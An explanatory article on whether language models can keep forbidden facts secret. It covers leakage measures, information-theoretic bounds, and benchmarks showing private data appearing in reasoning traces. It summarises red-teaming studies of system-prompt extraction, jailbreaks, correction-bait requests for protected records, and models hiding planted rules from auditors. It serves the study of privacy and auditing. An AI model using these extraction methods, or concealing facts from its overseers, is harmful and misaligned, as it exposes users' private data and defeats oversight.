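# Can a Language Model That Reasons About a Forbidden Fact Avoid Revealing It?

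## What would it mean for a model to keep a fact to itself?

A language model is a computer program that produces text in response to text. Companies use language models as assistants, which can do more when they have access to information such as calendars, medical records, passwords, and internal accounts. Some of that information should never reach the user, and companies usually protect it by instructing the model, in ordinary language, not to disclose it. A *forbidden fact* is information that a model holds and has been told or trained not to disclose. Researchers in machine learning and computer security study whether a model can process such a fact, even just to decide what to leave out, without revealing any sign of it.

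*Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman and West, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a company's financial assistant is told not to mention that the company is low on capital. Someone asks it for a report on an unrelated topic. The report never states the forbidden fact, but it contains phrases like "running out of money" and "sufficient capital", and an attentive reader may start to wonder. The assistant has followed its instruction literally, but whether it has kept the secret depends on what keeping a secret means, and there are at least three reasonable answers.

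### How a model comes to hold a fact

A model reads and writes text in *tokens*, units about the size of a word or part of a word. It uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software running the model picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Because the choice is random, the same question can get different replies.

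Keeping a secret is awkward for a language model because the probability of each new token can depend on all the text before it. If that text includes "we have two months of cash left", the later probabilities may differ a little from what they would have been with "two years". Nothing in the procedure isolates that sentence from the rest of the text. An instruction to keep quiet about it is also text, and it works by shifting the same probabilities.

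That instruction normally goes in the *system prompt*, the text that a developer (a company building a product on the model) places before the user's messages. Users often cannot see it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, reserves "system" for OpenAI's own messages and calls the developer's instructions "developer" messages. Researchers, however, commonly use "system prompt" for the developer's instructions too.

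Many current models also write a *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought: text that the model produces for itself before the *final answer*, which is the part addressed to the user. The trace consists of ordinary tokens, and the final answer depends on them as it depends on the prompt. In the 2025 document OpenAI states that users and developers see the hidden trace at most in summarized form. It gives two reasons: the trace may contain material that would violate its policies in an answer, and competitors might profit from it. (OpenAI has since reorganized the document around five values, as OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains, so these definitions are those of October 2025.)

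A forbidden fact can be in the prompt, which includes the system prompt, the user's messages and any documents or memory files the software has loaded. It can also be in the *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts and that turn input text into probabilities. A fact in the weights isn't stored as a sentence that somebody could find and delete. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues deliberately trained secrets into models' weights for *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025).

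The fact can also arise in the model's own earlier reasoning. Suppose the cash assistant receives a bank balance of $600,000 and monthly costs of $300,000, and nobody has marked either figure as confidential. Once the trace divides one by the other, it contains the forbidden fact. Removing every sensitive sentence from the prompt would not have prevented this. Often the trace just copies the fact from the prompt. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models repeated private data from the prompt in their traces despite explicit instructions not to.

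### Who wants the secret kept

The obvious reasons for secrecy are privacy and security. A password is useless once it is public, and a patient has a claim to decide who learns a diagnosis. But privacy seldom means keeping a fact from everyone. Green and colleagues give the example of an assistant that may share a medication history with a healthcare provider but not with a travel booking website. The provider needs the history, so a model that never mentioned it would fail at its job.

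Secrecy is sometimes the problem, because a model may have learned a hidden rule or fact in training that it conceals when the people responsible for it ask. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues give an auditor the task of reconstructing a secret constraint built into a model's behaviour. The researchers put the secret there themselves, making this a *planted-secret model*, so they can score each method of finding it against the right answer. The auditor relies on leakage as evidence, and a technique that made a model's text reveal nothing about a patient's diagnosis could also be used to make it reveal nothing about a hidden rule.

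### Three standards of secrecy

The least demanding standard is *literal secrecy*, which means that the exact words of the fact never appear in what the observer sees. (An *observer* is anyone who tries to learn the fact from what the model emits.) A text search can check this. Privacy benchmarks usually go a bit further. According to *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026), the benchmarks' automated judges look for the secret stated verbatim, paraphrased or directly implied, and record no leak if they find none of these.

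*Practical secrecy* means that an observer who has read the output cannot name the fact. This is probably what most people mean by keeping a secret, but it gives odd results when the fact has very few or very many possible values. An observer who has read nothing can name a yes-or-no fact half the time by tossing a coin. With a four-digit PIN, the output can reveal a lot while the observer still cannot name the fact. If the output gives away the first two digits, the number of possible PINs falls from 10,000 to 100, but the observer's next guess is still right only one time in a hundred, so by this standard the secret has more or less survived.

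*Complete secrecy* requires that what the observer sees has the same probability distribution whichever fact the model holds. Suppose two companies are identical except that one is short of cash. Each has the same assistant and asks it for the same report a thousand times. Under complete secrecy, the two piles of reports differ only by chance. The phrase "running out of money" may appear in some reports, but it is equally likely in both piles, so a reader who sees it learns nothing about whether the company is short of cash.

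Complete secrecy and literal secrecy can therefore conflict. Suppose someone repeatedly asks a model for random four-digit numbers. If the model is as likely to print the PIN as any other number, it will sometimes print it, which breaks literal secrecy but doesn't reveal which number is the PIN. A model that prints every number except the PIN maintains literal secrecy, but after enough requests the PIN can be identified as the only number missing. Fairoze and colleagues observed this kind of avoidance in several commercial models.

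Measurements already show a wide gap between these standards. The models that Fairoze and colleagues tested refused every direct request for a secret number, but their replies to ordinary requests still carried information about it. Holtzman and West had models write stories while holding a secret word. The word never appeared in a story, but a second model, given one secret word and two stories, could often pick the story whose writer had held that word. Current models seem well able to avoid stating a secret, but this is little evidence that their output doesn't reveal it in other ways.

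Whether a model keeps a fact completely secret depends on what else the model might have held. If the only alternatives are "short of cash" and "not short of cash", an assistant can keep the secret completely by declining all questions about money in the same way in both cases. The observer learns that finances are off limits but nothing about their state. If the alternatives also include an assistant with no secret and no instruction, the same refusal reveals that there is something to hide.

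### The origin in computer security

The idea behind complete secrecy is *noninterference*, which Goguen and Meseguer (1982) proposed in *Security Policies and Security Models* as a precise way to state what a secure computer must not do. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does with a given set of commands affects what the second group can see.

Their formal version treats the computer as a machine that has a state, changes it in response to commands, and shows each user some output. Let $w$ be any sequence of commands, each labelled with the user who issued it. Let $w_{-G}$ be the same sequence after deleting every command from the group $G$. Then $G$ does not interfere with a user $u$ if, for every possible $w$,

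$$\mathrm{out}_u(w) = \mathrm{out}_u(w_{-G}).$$

In other words, $u$'s screen would look exactly the same if the secret-holders had never used the machine. In one of the paper's examples, a file does not exist at the start. If the commands for creating and changing it do not interfere with $u$, the system will always report to $u$ that there is no such file, whatever other people have done with it.

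Ryan (2001), in *Mathematical Models of Computer Security*, describes noninterference as an attempt to characterize the absence of information flow. He notes that Goguen and Meseguer's paper is usually cited for the idea, although Cohen and Feiertag had done related work earlier. He also points out that secrecy cannot be captured by outlawing certain behaviours, which applies directly to language models. A rule such as "never print the password" outlaws a behaviour, so a single transcript can show that a model broke it. Noninterference compares what the model did with what it would have done if the secret were different, and a single transcript shows only what it did. A reader therefore cannot tell from the cash report alone whether it meets the standard of complete secrecy.

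Two adjustments carry the definition over to language models. The forbidden fact takes the place of the secret-holders' commands. And because a model picks its tokens at random, it makes no sense to ask for identical outputs, so one asks for identical probabilities:

$$P(v \mid q, f) = P(v \mid q, f')$$

for every pair of possible facts $f$ and $f'$, every series of questions $q$ and every view $v$ that the observer might end up with. This goes beyond what Goguen and Meseguer set out to do, since they explicitly left aside secrets that someone infers, by logic or by statistics, from information that person is allowed to have. With language models, statistical inference is most of the problem. Fairoze and colleagues arrive at a softened version of the same condition when they discuss defences: the distribution of a model's outputs would have to be approximately the same whatever the protected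 value is.

### Measuring how far a model falls short

*Leakage* occurs when what an observer sees depends on the forbidden fact, even if the output never states it. One way to detect it is a *distinguishing test*, in which an observer must decide which of two possible facts the model held. Fairoze and colleagues set up a general version as a game. A challenger draws a context for the model at random and hides it from the observer. The observer sends the model a fixed number of prompts, reads the replies, and then answers a yes-or-no question about the context, such as whether it contains a particular medical condition. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand, guessing is right 50% of the time. *Membership inference* is a test of this form in which the observer decides whether a given text was in a model's training data or its prompt.

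The best strategy in the game is to work out how probable the observed replies would have been given each of the two possible facts, and choose the fact that makes them more probable. An outsider does not know these probabilities but can estimate them without access to the victim's prompt. The outsider writes a similar prompt, inserts each fact in turn, sends both versions to the same public model many times, and studies how the replies differ.

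An observer who reliably scores below 50% on such a test has also found a leak, because reversing every answer turns 40% into 60%. No such test can prove complete secrecy. A score close to 50% shows only that this observer could not tell the facts apart with this many replies, and a better observer might.

The second measure is *mutual information*, the average number of bits that an observation reveals about the fact. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, apply it to attacks on language models. They write $T$ for what the attacker wants to know and $Z$ for everything observable in one response, and define the leak per query as

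$$I(Z;T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(z,t)}{p(z)\,p(t)}\right].$$

The fraction is how often an observation and a fact occur together, divided by how often they would if they were unrelated. If they are unrelated, the fraction is always 1, its logarithm is 0, and the observer learns nothing. Secrecy is complete exactly when the mutual information between the fact and the observer's whole view is zero.

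A small example connects the two measures. Suppose that a model can hold fact A or fact B, each with probability one half. It brings up a certain theme, say thrift, in 60% of its replies if the fact is A and in 40% if it is B. The observer sees one reply and guesses A if thrift comes up and B if it does not. This guess is right 60% of the time. For the mutual information, note that thrift comes up in half of all replies, so a matching pair (thrift with A, or no thrift with B) has probability 0.3 where unrelated events would give 0.25, and a mismatched pair has probability 0.2 where they would also give 0.25. Therefore

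$$I = 0.6\,\log_2\frac{0.3}{0.25} + 0.4\,\log_2\frac{0.2}{0.25} \approx 0.03 \text{ bits}.$$

Three hundredths of a bit per reply is small, but an observer can combine many replies. If the observer collects 100 independent replies and takes a majority vote, tossing a coin if there is a tie, the vote is right about 98% of the time. About 60 of the replies will mention thrift under A and about 40 under B, with typical random variation of only about 5 either way. With ten replies, the vote would be right about 73% of the time. The bits do not simply add up, since 100 times 0.03 is about 3 and the fact contains only one bit. Later replies partly repeat what earlier ones have shown, but the observer still ends up with most of that bit. A figure for leakage per reply therefore means little without a figure for how many replies the observer can get.

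### Who can see what

In practice, the observer's view $v$ consists of *channels*, observable things that can carry information about the fact. Different observers have access to different channels. In the table below, the provider is the company that runs the model on its computers. The researcher with the weights runs a private copy and sees everything about those runs, but nothing of anyone else's conversations. The eavesdropper sees only encrypted network traffic.

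| Channel | User | Developer | Provider | Network eavesdropper | Researcher with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer, including refusals and style | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Reasoning trace | sometimes, or a summary | sometimes, or a summary | yes | no | yes |
| Probabilities of individual tokens | rarely | on some services | yes | no | yes |
| Response time and message length | yes | yes | yes | yes, roughly | yes |
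| Internal activity of the model | no | no | yes | no | yes |

Which row matters depends on where the fact is stored. If a developer wrote it into the system prompt, the developer already knows it, and the provider can usually read the prompt directly. The observers who matter are then users and anyone who receives the output after them, such as the recipients of emails an assistant writes. If the fact is in the weights, anyone with a copy of them can question the model any number of times and examine its internal activity while it answers. This access helps auditors, but it is a problem for a company that released a model with something private in it.

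Goguen and Meseguer assumed that their output function included everything the system gave a user. For a language model, that includes response time and message length as well as the words, which makes the assumption easy to violate by oversight. Response time and message length are *side channels*, meaning they can carry information although nobody intended them to. If the cash assistant writes equally bland reports for both companies but takes two seconds longer when money is short, complete secrecy has failed, because an eavesdropper could detect the shortage from the delay without being able to read the report.

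## Can a model use a fact without giving any of it away?

An assistant may need a forbidden fact to do its job well. Suppose a supplier asks a company's assistant to choose between paying in 30 days with a discount and paying in 90 days at full price. If the company is short of cash, 90 days is better; otherwise, 30 days is. If the assistant always picks the better terms, the supplier can work out from a single reply whether the company is short of cash. The assistant could reveal nothing by tossing a coin, but it would then pick the wrong terms half the time. Between these extremes, how much the assistant leaks limits how much it can gain from the fact, which can be proved in a few lines.

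### The price of using a fact

The fact is either A or B, each with probability one half. Let $P_A(y)$ be the probability that the model produces the output $y$ when it holds A, and $P_B(y)$ the same for B. These two distributions together are the model's *policy*. Let $u_A(y)$ be the quality of the output $y$ when the fact is A, scored from 0 to 1, and $u_B(y)$ the same for B.

An observer who knows the policy does best by naming whichever fact makes the observed output more probable. This guess is right with probability

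$$a = \tfrac12 \sum_y \max\big(P_A(y), P_B(y)\big) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 \sum_y \big|P_A(y)-P_B(y)\big|.$$

Now compare the model with an ignorant one that tosses a coin, pretends that the fact is whatever the coin shows, and otherwise follows the same policy. Whatever the real fact is, the ignorant model's output has the average distribution $\tfrac12(P_A+P_B)$. Subtracting its expected quality from that of the original model gives

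$$\tfrac14 \sum_y \big(P_A(y)-P_B(y)\big)\big(u_A(y)-u_B(y)\big).$$

Two scores between 0 and 1 differ by at most 1, so this is at most $\tfrac14\sum_y|P_A(y)-P_B(y)|$, which equals $a-\tfrac12$. There may be better ways to ignore the fact than tossing a coin, but comparing the model with a better one only makes its gain smaller. Therefore

$$\text{gain from using the fact} \;\le\; a - \tfrac12.$$

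If using the fact raises quality by 0.2, an observer who knows the policy can name the fact at least 70% of the time. In the supplier example, an assistant that picks the better terms 70% of the time scores 0.7, while the best policy that ignores the fact scores 0.5. The supplier who guesses the fact from the terms is right exactly 70% of the time, so the 70% minimum can't be raised in general.

Under complete secrecy the observer does no better than chance, so $a$ is one half and the gain is zero. A model can therefore keep a fact completely secret only if it performs no better than a model that never had the fact. The proof doesn't depend on how the model arrives at its output, so long and careful reasoning does not get around the limit. The model can still reason about the fact, as long as this doesn't change how likely the observer is to see any given output.

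For many requests, the best reply is the same whatever the fact is, so a model can ignore the fact without making its reply worse. A report on an unrelated topic, for example, is no better for containing the phrase "running out of money". The limit on using a fact without revealing it also applies only to output that the observer can see. An assistant that passes a patient's medication history to a doctor and books the patient's flight through a travel website can make full use of the history with the doctor without revealing any of it to the website. The conflict arises when the person who must not learn the fact benefits from its use or sees someone else benefit.

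The inequality also gives only the minimum leakage that a given gain requires. A model can leak far more than that and gain nothing.

The same comparison works for any number of possible facts. Combined with Pinsker's inequality, a standard result of information theory, it limits the gain to at most about $0.59\sqrt{I}$, where $I$ is the mutual information in bits between the fact and the output. Because of the square root, a leak of a hundredth of a bit still allows a gain of up to 0.06, and cutting the leakage to a hundredth of its size cuts the possible gain only to a tenth. Repeated choices can reveal much more. An assistant that picks the better payment terms 60% of the time gains 0.1 and leaves any one supplier with a poor guess at the fact. But if it chooses independently for 100 suppliers and they compare the terms it chose, they can identify the fact almost every time, as in the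 earlier example of replies that mention thrift.

### A game that rewards a small leak

The inequality limits the best possible policy. *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu, 2025) tests how far actual models are from a good compromise by having them play The Chameleon, a party game in which players can lose by revealing too much or too little. In the paper's version, four players see the same list of 16 words. Three of them also know which word is the secret one, and the fourth, the chameleon, does not. Each player says one word in turn, and then all four vote on who the chameleon is. The chameleon wins if they pick someone else, or if they pick correctly but the chameleon then guesses the secret word in one try.

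The three informed players therefore have to show each other that they know the word without revealing it to the chameleon. Alternatively, they could give clues that reveal nothing about the word and agree to always vote for the first player. That player is the chameleon a quarter of the time, and a chameleon with no information guesses the wrong word 15 times out of 16, so they would win about 23% of games.

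Every model did worse. In 100 games among copies of OpenAI's GPT-5, the informed players found the chameleon 64 times, but the chameleon then named the secret word every time, so the informed players won no games. The other five models won between 2% and 11% of games against copies of themselves. The first informed player's word gave away most of the information. A GPT-4.1 chameleon that saw only that word could name the secret about 85% of the time, and seeing all three informed players' words raised this to about 95%.

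The game allows a better result. Karabag and colleagues describe a strategy in which each informed player names a subset of the remaining words that still contains the secret one, so that the list shrinks by a fixed number of words each turn. The chameleon has to shrink the list too, and may expose itself by accidentally removing the secret word. Because the list shrinks slowly, the chameleon still has several words to choose from when it makes its final guess. With four players and 15 words, their formula shows that the strategy guarantees the informed players a win in about 33% of games. This is not quite a fair target for the models, which had to improvise with single words and could not agree on a code beforehand. The 23% policy also requires an agreement about whom to vote for. Still, it is hard to explain a score of zero by these disadvantages.

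Asking for more discretion did not help much. When the researchers instructed Llama 3.1 70B players to be as cryptic as possible, an exposed chameleon guessed correctly 68% of the time instead of 86%. But the informed players also found the chameleon in only 22% of games instead of 44%, so their win rate rose only from 6% to 7%. They leaked less but also recognized each other less, which is the trade-off the inequality describes. Steering the model towards concealment by adding a fixed vector to its internal activity lowered the chameleon's rate of correct guesses to 48% and raised the informed players' win rate to 11%, still less than half of what they could have achieved by ignoring the word.

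### Secrets that a model has to invent

In The Chameleon, each informed player's prompt contains the secret word. In some other tasks, the model has to make up the secret itself, so it is not obvious that there is any fact to keep.

On 25 November 2025, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 3 to host a game of Hangman by thinking of a word for the player to guess letter by letter (*LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, 2026). The summary of Gemini's reasoning showed that it had chosen "GALAXY". When the player asked whether there was an A, the model reasoned with the word "JUNGLE" instead and replied that there was not. The service had discarded the first reasoning trace before the second turn, so the model had access only to the visible conversation, which showed six blanks but not the word.

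The researchers turn this observation into a theorem. They define a *public-only chat agent* as one whose reply $y_t$ at turn $t$ depends, apart from chance, only on the visible conversation so far, $H_{t-1}$, and the user's new message $x_t$:

$$y_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_{t-1}, x_t).$$

In a *private state interactive task*, the agent privately picks a secret $s$ at the start and must then reply according to a fixed rule $R(s, H_{t-1}, x_t)$. In Hangman, the rule is to show where the guessed letter occurs in the word. *Hidden-state consistency* requires all replies to follow the rule for one fixed secret. *Public underdetermination* requires the visible conversation to fit at least one other secret until the rules of the game determine the answer. The theorem states that no public-only agent can guarantee both.

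For the proof, suppose that the conversation so far fits two words, $s$ and $s'$, and that the player asks about a letter for which the rule requires different replies. To follow the rule, an agent must always give one reply when the secret is $s$ and the other when it is $s'$. But a public-only agent has the same reply probabilities in both cases, because its input is the same conversation and message, and it can't give two different replies with probability 1 each. Adding randomness doesn't help, because the random choice doesn't depend on the secret either.

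As written, the definitions allow a counterexample to the theorem. A host hard-wired to use the word "planet" in every game meets both requirements without keeping private state between turns, because its replies are always consistent with one word and it never reveals that word sooner than the rules require. The proof relies on the unstated assumption that the host could equally have held $s'$ in the same conversation, which rules out this host and makes the theorem sound. Requiring secrecy even from an observer who knows the host's policy would also rule it out, since that observer would know the word before the first guess. The repaired theorem is the extreme case of the trade-off above. A public-only host behaves identically whichever word it is supposed to hold, so it keeps the word perfectly secret and, for the same reason, can't act on it.

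A host that hasn't chosen a word can still get through a game undetected. At each guess, it can find a word that fits all its earlier replies and answer as if it had chosen that word. If it does this carefully, its replies always fit at least one word, so the transcript doesn't show that the host had no word in mind until the end. Detecting this, like testing for complete secrecy, requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

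Baldelli and colleagues make this comparison by copying the conversation. An automatic player first exchanges four turns with the model. In one copy, the player then asks the model to reveal its word. In each of five other copies, the player asks whether the secret is a different candidate word. All five candidates fit the game so far, and one is the word revealed in the first copy. The model passes if it confirms the revealed word, rejects the other four and has not already given the secret away. The researchers ran 50 games for each combination of model and memory system. The table shows the percentage of Hangman games passed.

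| What the model can see besides the conversation | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Notes retrieved from the public conversation (best of four systems) | 6 | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| Private notes that the model updates when it chooses | 50 | 72 | 12 | 78 |
| Private notes that a fixed procedure has it rewrite every turn | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |
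| All of its earlier reasoning | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |

Ordinary memory systems made hardly any difference, because they store what was said in the conversation and nobody had said the word. Letting the models keep their reasoning, or a short private note, mostly solved the problem. The few passes without private state may come partly from the "planet" loophole, in which a model falls back on the same word each time and so can pass without remembering anything, though its secret is then easy to guess. When asked to reveal their secrets, the models strongly favoured certain words, and GPT-OSS 120B chose "planet" so often that it had the narrowest range of any model.

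In the second, more realistic task, the model had to keep a medical condition secret while a student asked about symptoms. GPT-OSS 120B passed 26% of these games without private state and 96% with private notes. Qwen3 32B passed only 18% with the same kind of notes and 16% with all its reasoning, largely because it tended to name the condition in the conversation.

*Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested in another way whether models had a secret at all. The researchers told 17 models to think of an integer between 1 and 10, inserted a reply in which the model claimed to have done so, and then asked 200 times for each number whether it was the one. If a model had picked a number each time and answered honestly, its rates of "yes" for the ten numbers would add up to 1. Seven models never said yes. One version of GPT-4o came close, with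 a total of 1.085, but this seems to have been luck, since its total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20. These results are unsurprising, because the inserted reply contained no number and no reasoning from which to recover one.

Huang and colleagues' other main test is harder to interpret. They asked a model to imagine an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with other things, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 173 of 200 games. When they told it the object with every question, it still contradicted itself in 158 games, so most of the contradictions can't be due to forgetting the object.

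The theorem covers only agents that must invent a secret and keep no private state from one turn to the next. It does not cover an assistant with a password in its system prompt, because the software shows it the same prompt at every turn. It also does not cover models that can still see their earlier reasoning, which are now common. *Reasoning models*, in OpenAI's developer documentation, described the arrangement that the Hangman researchers assumed, with reasoning discarded between turns. OpenAI now also offers a setting for some models that carries forward the available reasoning from earlier turns. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the company's recent models keep the reasoning from all earlier turns by default if the developer sends it back with the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models that failed at Hangman in November 2025, keeps only the current turn's reasoning.

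For most forbidden facts, then, the Hangman theorem doesn't prevent a model from using the fact consistently, because the model has access to it at every turn. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the fact stays secret either, since that depends on how much each reply reveals.

### How many questions it takes

An attacker who learns a little from each reply can keep asking. If one reply reveals at most $I$ bits about a secret $T$, how many queries $N$ does it take to learn the secret with a probability of error no greater than $\varepsilon$? Kaneko and Baldwin give the answer

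$$N \ge \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I}.$$

Under this formula, halving the leakage doubles the number of queries an attacker needs. The researchers checked this relationship on seven models: DeepSeek-R1, a small version of GPT-4o, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. The attacker tried to extract system prompts, obtain harmful answers (*jailbreaking*) or recover articles that the researchers had tried to make the model forget. The attacker always saw the answer, and in some cases also saw the token probabilities, the reasoning trace or both.

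Attackers needed far fewer queries when they could see more of the model's output. Attacks that adapted to the model's replies took about a thousand queries with answers alone, about a hundred with token probabilities, and a few dozen with the full reasoning trace. One method had a second model rewrite each failed request in light of the reply, including any visible reasoning. Another adjusted the request piece by piece, using token probabilities to see which changes made compliance more likely. For these attacks, the number of queries was almost exactly inversely proportional to the measured leakage. Attacks that repeatedly paraphrased the same request showed no such pattern.

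The experiments are good evidence that showing an attacker more speeds up an attack. They are weaker evidence for the formula, because $T$ in the experiments was a label recording whether the attack had succeeded, not a secret. In the jailbreak tests, a content classifier assigned this label from the text of the answer. Anyone with the answer could therefore in principle work out the label, so the mutual information is just the uncertainty about whether an attempt will succeed. An attack that works in 1% of attempts needs about 100 attempts and has 0.08 bits of "leakage", while one that works in 10% of attempts needs about 10 and has 0.47 bits. Higher leakage would therefore go with fewer queries even if the model had no secret.

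The formula itself is wrong for yes-or-no facts. Suppose the secret is the result of a fair coin toss and the model states it outright when asked. The reply carries one bit, and the attacker is certain after one query, but the formula implies that even an error of at most one in a thousand requires at least ten queries.

The last step of the proof is wrong. The proof starts from Fano's inequality, which relates an observer's error rate to their remaining uncertainty. Let $H(T)$ be the attacker's initial uncertainty in bits. After $N$ queries, at least $H(T) - NI$ bits remain. An attacker with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ has less than $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits left. Together these give $NI \ge H(T) - \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$, but the proof concludes that $NI \ge \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$, which does not follow.

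The error also matters when each reply is only a faint clue. In the thrift example, each reply carries about 0.03 bits, and a vote over 100 replies is wrong about 2% of the time. The formula would require about 190 replies for that error rate. For a yes-or-no fact with equally likely answers, Fano's inequality gives

$$N \ge \frac{1 - h(\varepsilon)}{I}, \qquad h(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon).$$

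At half a bit per query and an error of 5%, this is only two queries.

Kaneko and Baldwin also derive a bound for a secret with $K$ equally likely values, and this one holds:

$$N \ge \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 K - 1}{I}.$$

Take an access code of 16 random characters, each a digit or a letter in upper or lower case. There are 62 possibilities for each character, so the whole code contains $16 \times \log_2 62 \approx 95.3$ bits. For an error of 5% at half a bit per query,

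$$N \ge \frac{0.95 \times 95.3 - 1}{0.5} \approx 179.01,$$

so the attacker needs at least 180 queries. The shorter formula gives only 9. It is true in this case, since it follows from the longer one when $K$ is large, but it understates the attacker's task by a factor of 20. For a four-digit PIN, the longer formula gives at least 24 queries.

These are minimum figures, and an attacker may need many more. They hold only if no query can reveal more than half a bit, given everything the attacker has learned so far. An average over opening questions isn't enough, because an early reply may reveal which question to ask next. If a model prints the whole code for anyone who supplies the right customer number, nearly every first question is useless to the attacker. But once a reply discloses the customer number, one more question is enough to get the code.

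The size of the secret therefore matters as much as the rate at which it leaks. If a developer limits each user to 20 questions and ensures that no reply reveals more than half a bit, an attacker working alone learns at most 10 bits. By the longer formula, that attacker has at most about a 12% chance of naming the access code. For the PIN, the limit is about 83%, which is little protection. For a diagnosis that is either present or absent, there is no limit below 100%, because a single bit is enough to settle it.

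## Does the fact turn up in the written reasoning, and does reasoning protect the answer?

A reasoning model with a user's whole profile in its prompt can look up any detail at every turn, and it does much of this in writing. It can therefore write a forbidden fact in its reasoning trace but leave it out of its answer. Early privacy benchmarks could not detect this because they targeted models that did not reason this way. One of them, ConfAIde (Mireshghallah et al., 2023), applies *contextual integrity*, the theory that privacy depends on whether the flow of information suits the social setting. Green and colleagues applied the same theory but checked the trace as well as the answer.

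### How often the fact appears in the trace

Green and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to generate profiles of 20 fictional people, each with 26 details such as an age, a phone number, a health condition and a favourite food. They combined every detail of every person with eight scenarios, including booking a restaurant and booking a medical appointment, to make 4,160 prompts. In each prompt, the model being tested acts as the person's assistant and is asked to share one detail. Whether it should do so depends on the scenario. A doctor's office may have the person's age, for example, but a restaurant doesn't need it. The researchers also told the models to write a placeholder in the reasoning trace, such as the word "age" in angle brackets, instead of the real value.

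They tested 13 models. The eight that were reasoning models almost never used the placeholders. DeepSeek-R1 used them most often, in 5.4% of its traces, and the other seven used them in about 1% or fewer. Real values appeared in 19% of traces from s1-32B, 78% from its relative s1.1-32B, and roughly half from the other six. These figures cover the whole benchmark, including cases where the model was right to share the detail in its answer, but the instruction to use placeholders applied to every trace.

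Longer traces contained more private data. The researchers fixed the length of three models' reasoning by inserting a phrase such as "But, wait" whenever a model was about to stop early, and cutting the reasoning off at the chosen length. When they raised that length from 175 to 1,050 tokens, the share of traces with at least one private detail rose by 12.35 percentage points on average.

The summaries that users may see instead of the raw trace can also contain the secret. Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information*, built a benchmark called PasswordEval from 500 invented scenarios. Each system prompt contains a piece of confidential information and a password. The model must give the information to anyone who supplies the password, refuse everyone else, and never reveal the password itself. In one example, the information is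 the title of a campfire story, and a user asks for the story but admits forgetting the password. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly refused, but the reasoning summary that Google's service returned with the refusal contained both the title and the password. Sam and colleagues found that passwords often appeared in this model's summaries, although its answers to unauthorized users almost never revealed anything confidential.

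*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) reports figures for newer models. It compares Apertus 1.5, the open Swiss model that the title calls "sovereign", with five other families of open models. Each system prompt sets up a service, such as a hospital's patient portal, and contains the records of three invented people, one of whom is the logged-in user. A rule forbids the model to share the other two people's data, even in part, in translation or in summary.

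The user then makes one of seven requests. One asks directly for another person's social security number and diagnosis. Three are *correction baits*, which state a wrong value and ask the model to correct it. The other three ask the model to translate one record, summarize all the records, or export all the records. Across 90 combinations of service and language, this makes 630 requests. Another 270 requests are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a named person has a certain diagnosis. The table shows the percentage of completed replies that contained protected data when reasoning was on. For the yes-or-no questions, it shows how often the trace contained the record on which a one-word answer was based.

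| Model | 630 requests: data in the answer | 630 requests: data only in the trace | Yes-or-no questions: record only in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 79 | 7 | 87 |
| Apertus 70B | 51 | 20 | not tested |
| Qwen3 8B | 42 | 22 | 73 |
| Qwen3 32B | 23 | 27 | 74 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0 | 16 | 58 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 3 | 36 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 75 | 13 | 62 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 0 | 49 | 78 |

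A low figure in the middle column can mean that a model seldom wrote protected data anywhere, as with Gemma 4 31B, or that it has few trace-only leaks because most of its answers leaked as well, as with Apertus 8B. Half of Olmo 3.1 32B Think's replies contained protected data in the trace or the answer, but a test of answers alone would have found almost none of these leaks.

A model can infer a sensitive fact that the prompt never states. For *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025, since updated with models from 2026), Qiao, Liu and colleagues wrote 1,000 tasks in which the fact can be inferred only by combining two to five sources. In their opening example, an assistant uses a bank statement, a calendar, an address book and a search history to prepare an expense report for the user's manager. It sees a restaurant charge, a matching lunch appointment, a contact card for a competitor's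 recruiter and a search about non-compete clauses. Together these suggest that the user is looking for another job.

With reasoning on, four models wrote the sensitive conclusion in 82.4% of their reasoning traces and 81.4% of their answers. Of the 4,000 pairs of trace and answer, 71% contained it in both places, 11% only in the trace, 10% only in the answer and 8% in neither. In this part of the study, the models had no instruction to withhold the conclusion, so the figures measure how readily a model draws and states such a conclusion. They are weak evidence of how well it would obey an instruction to withhold one.

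### Why a model writes the value down

Green and colleagues read 100 traces containing private data to find out how the data got there. They gave 74.8% of their labels to recollection, where the trace simply stated the requested detail, such as the user's age. Another 16.5% went to traces that recalled several details, and 6.8% to traces that referred to the user by name. The researchers compare recollection to the difficulty of not picturing a pink elephant after being told not to.

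The comparison fits the behaviour, but token-by-token prediction explains it more directly. If the text so far includes a profile with the entry "age: 34" and a question about the user's age, a trace might naturally begin "The user's age is", and "34" is by far the most likely continuation. The model writes a placeholder only if an instruction much earlier in the text overrides that continuation.

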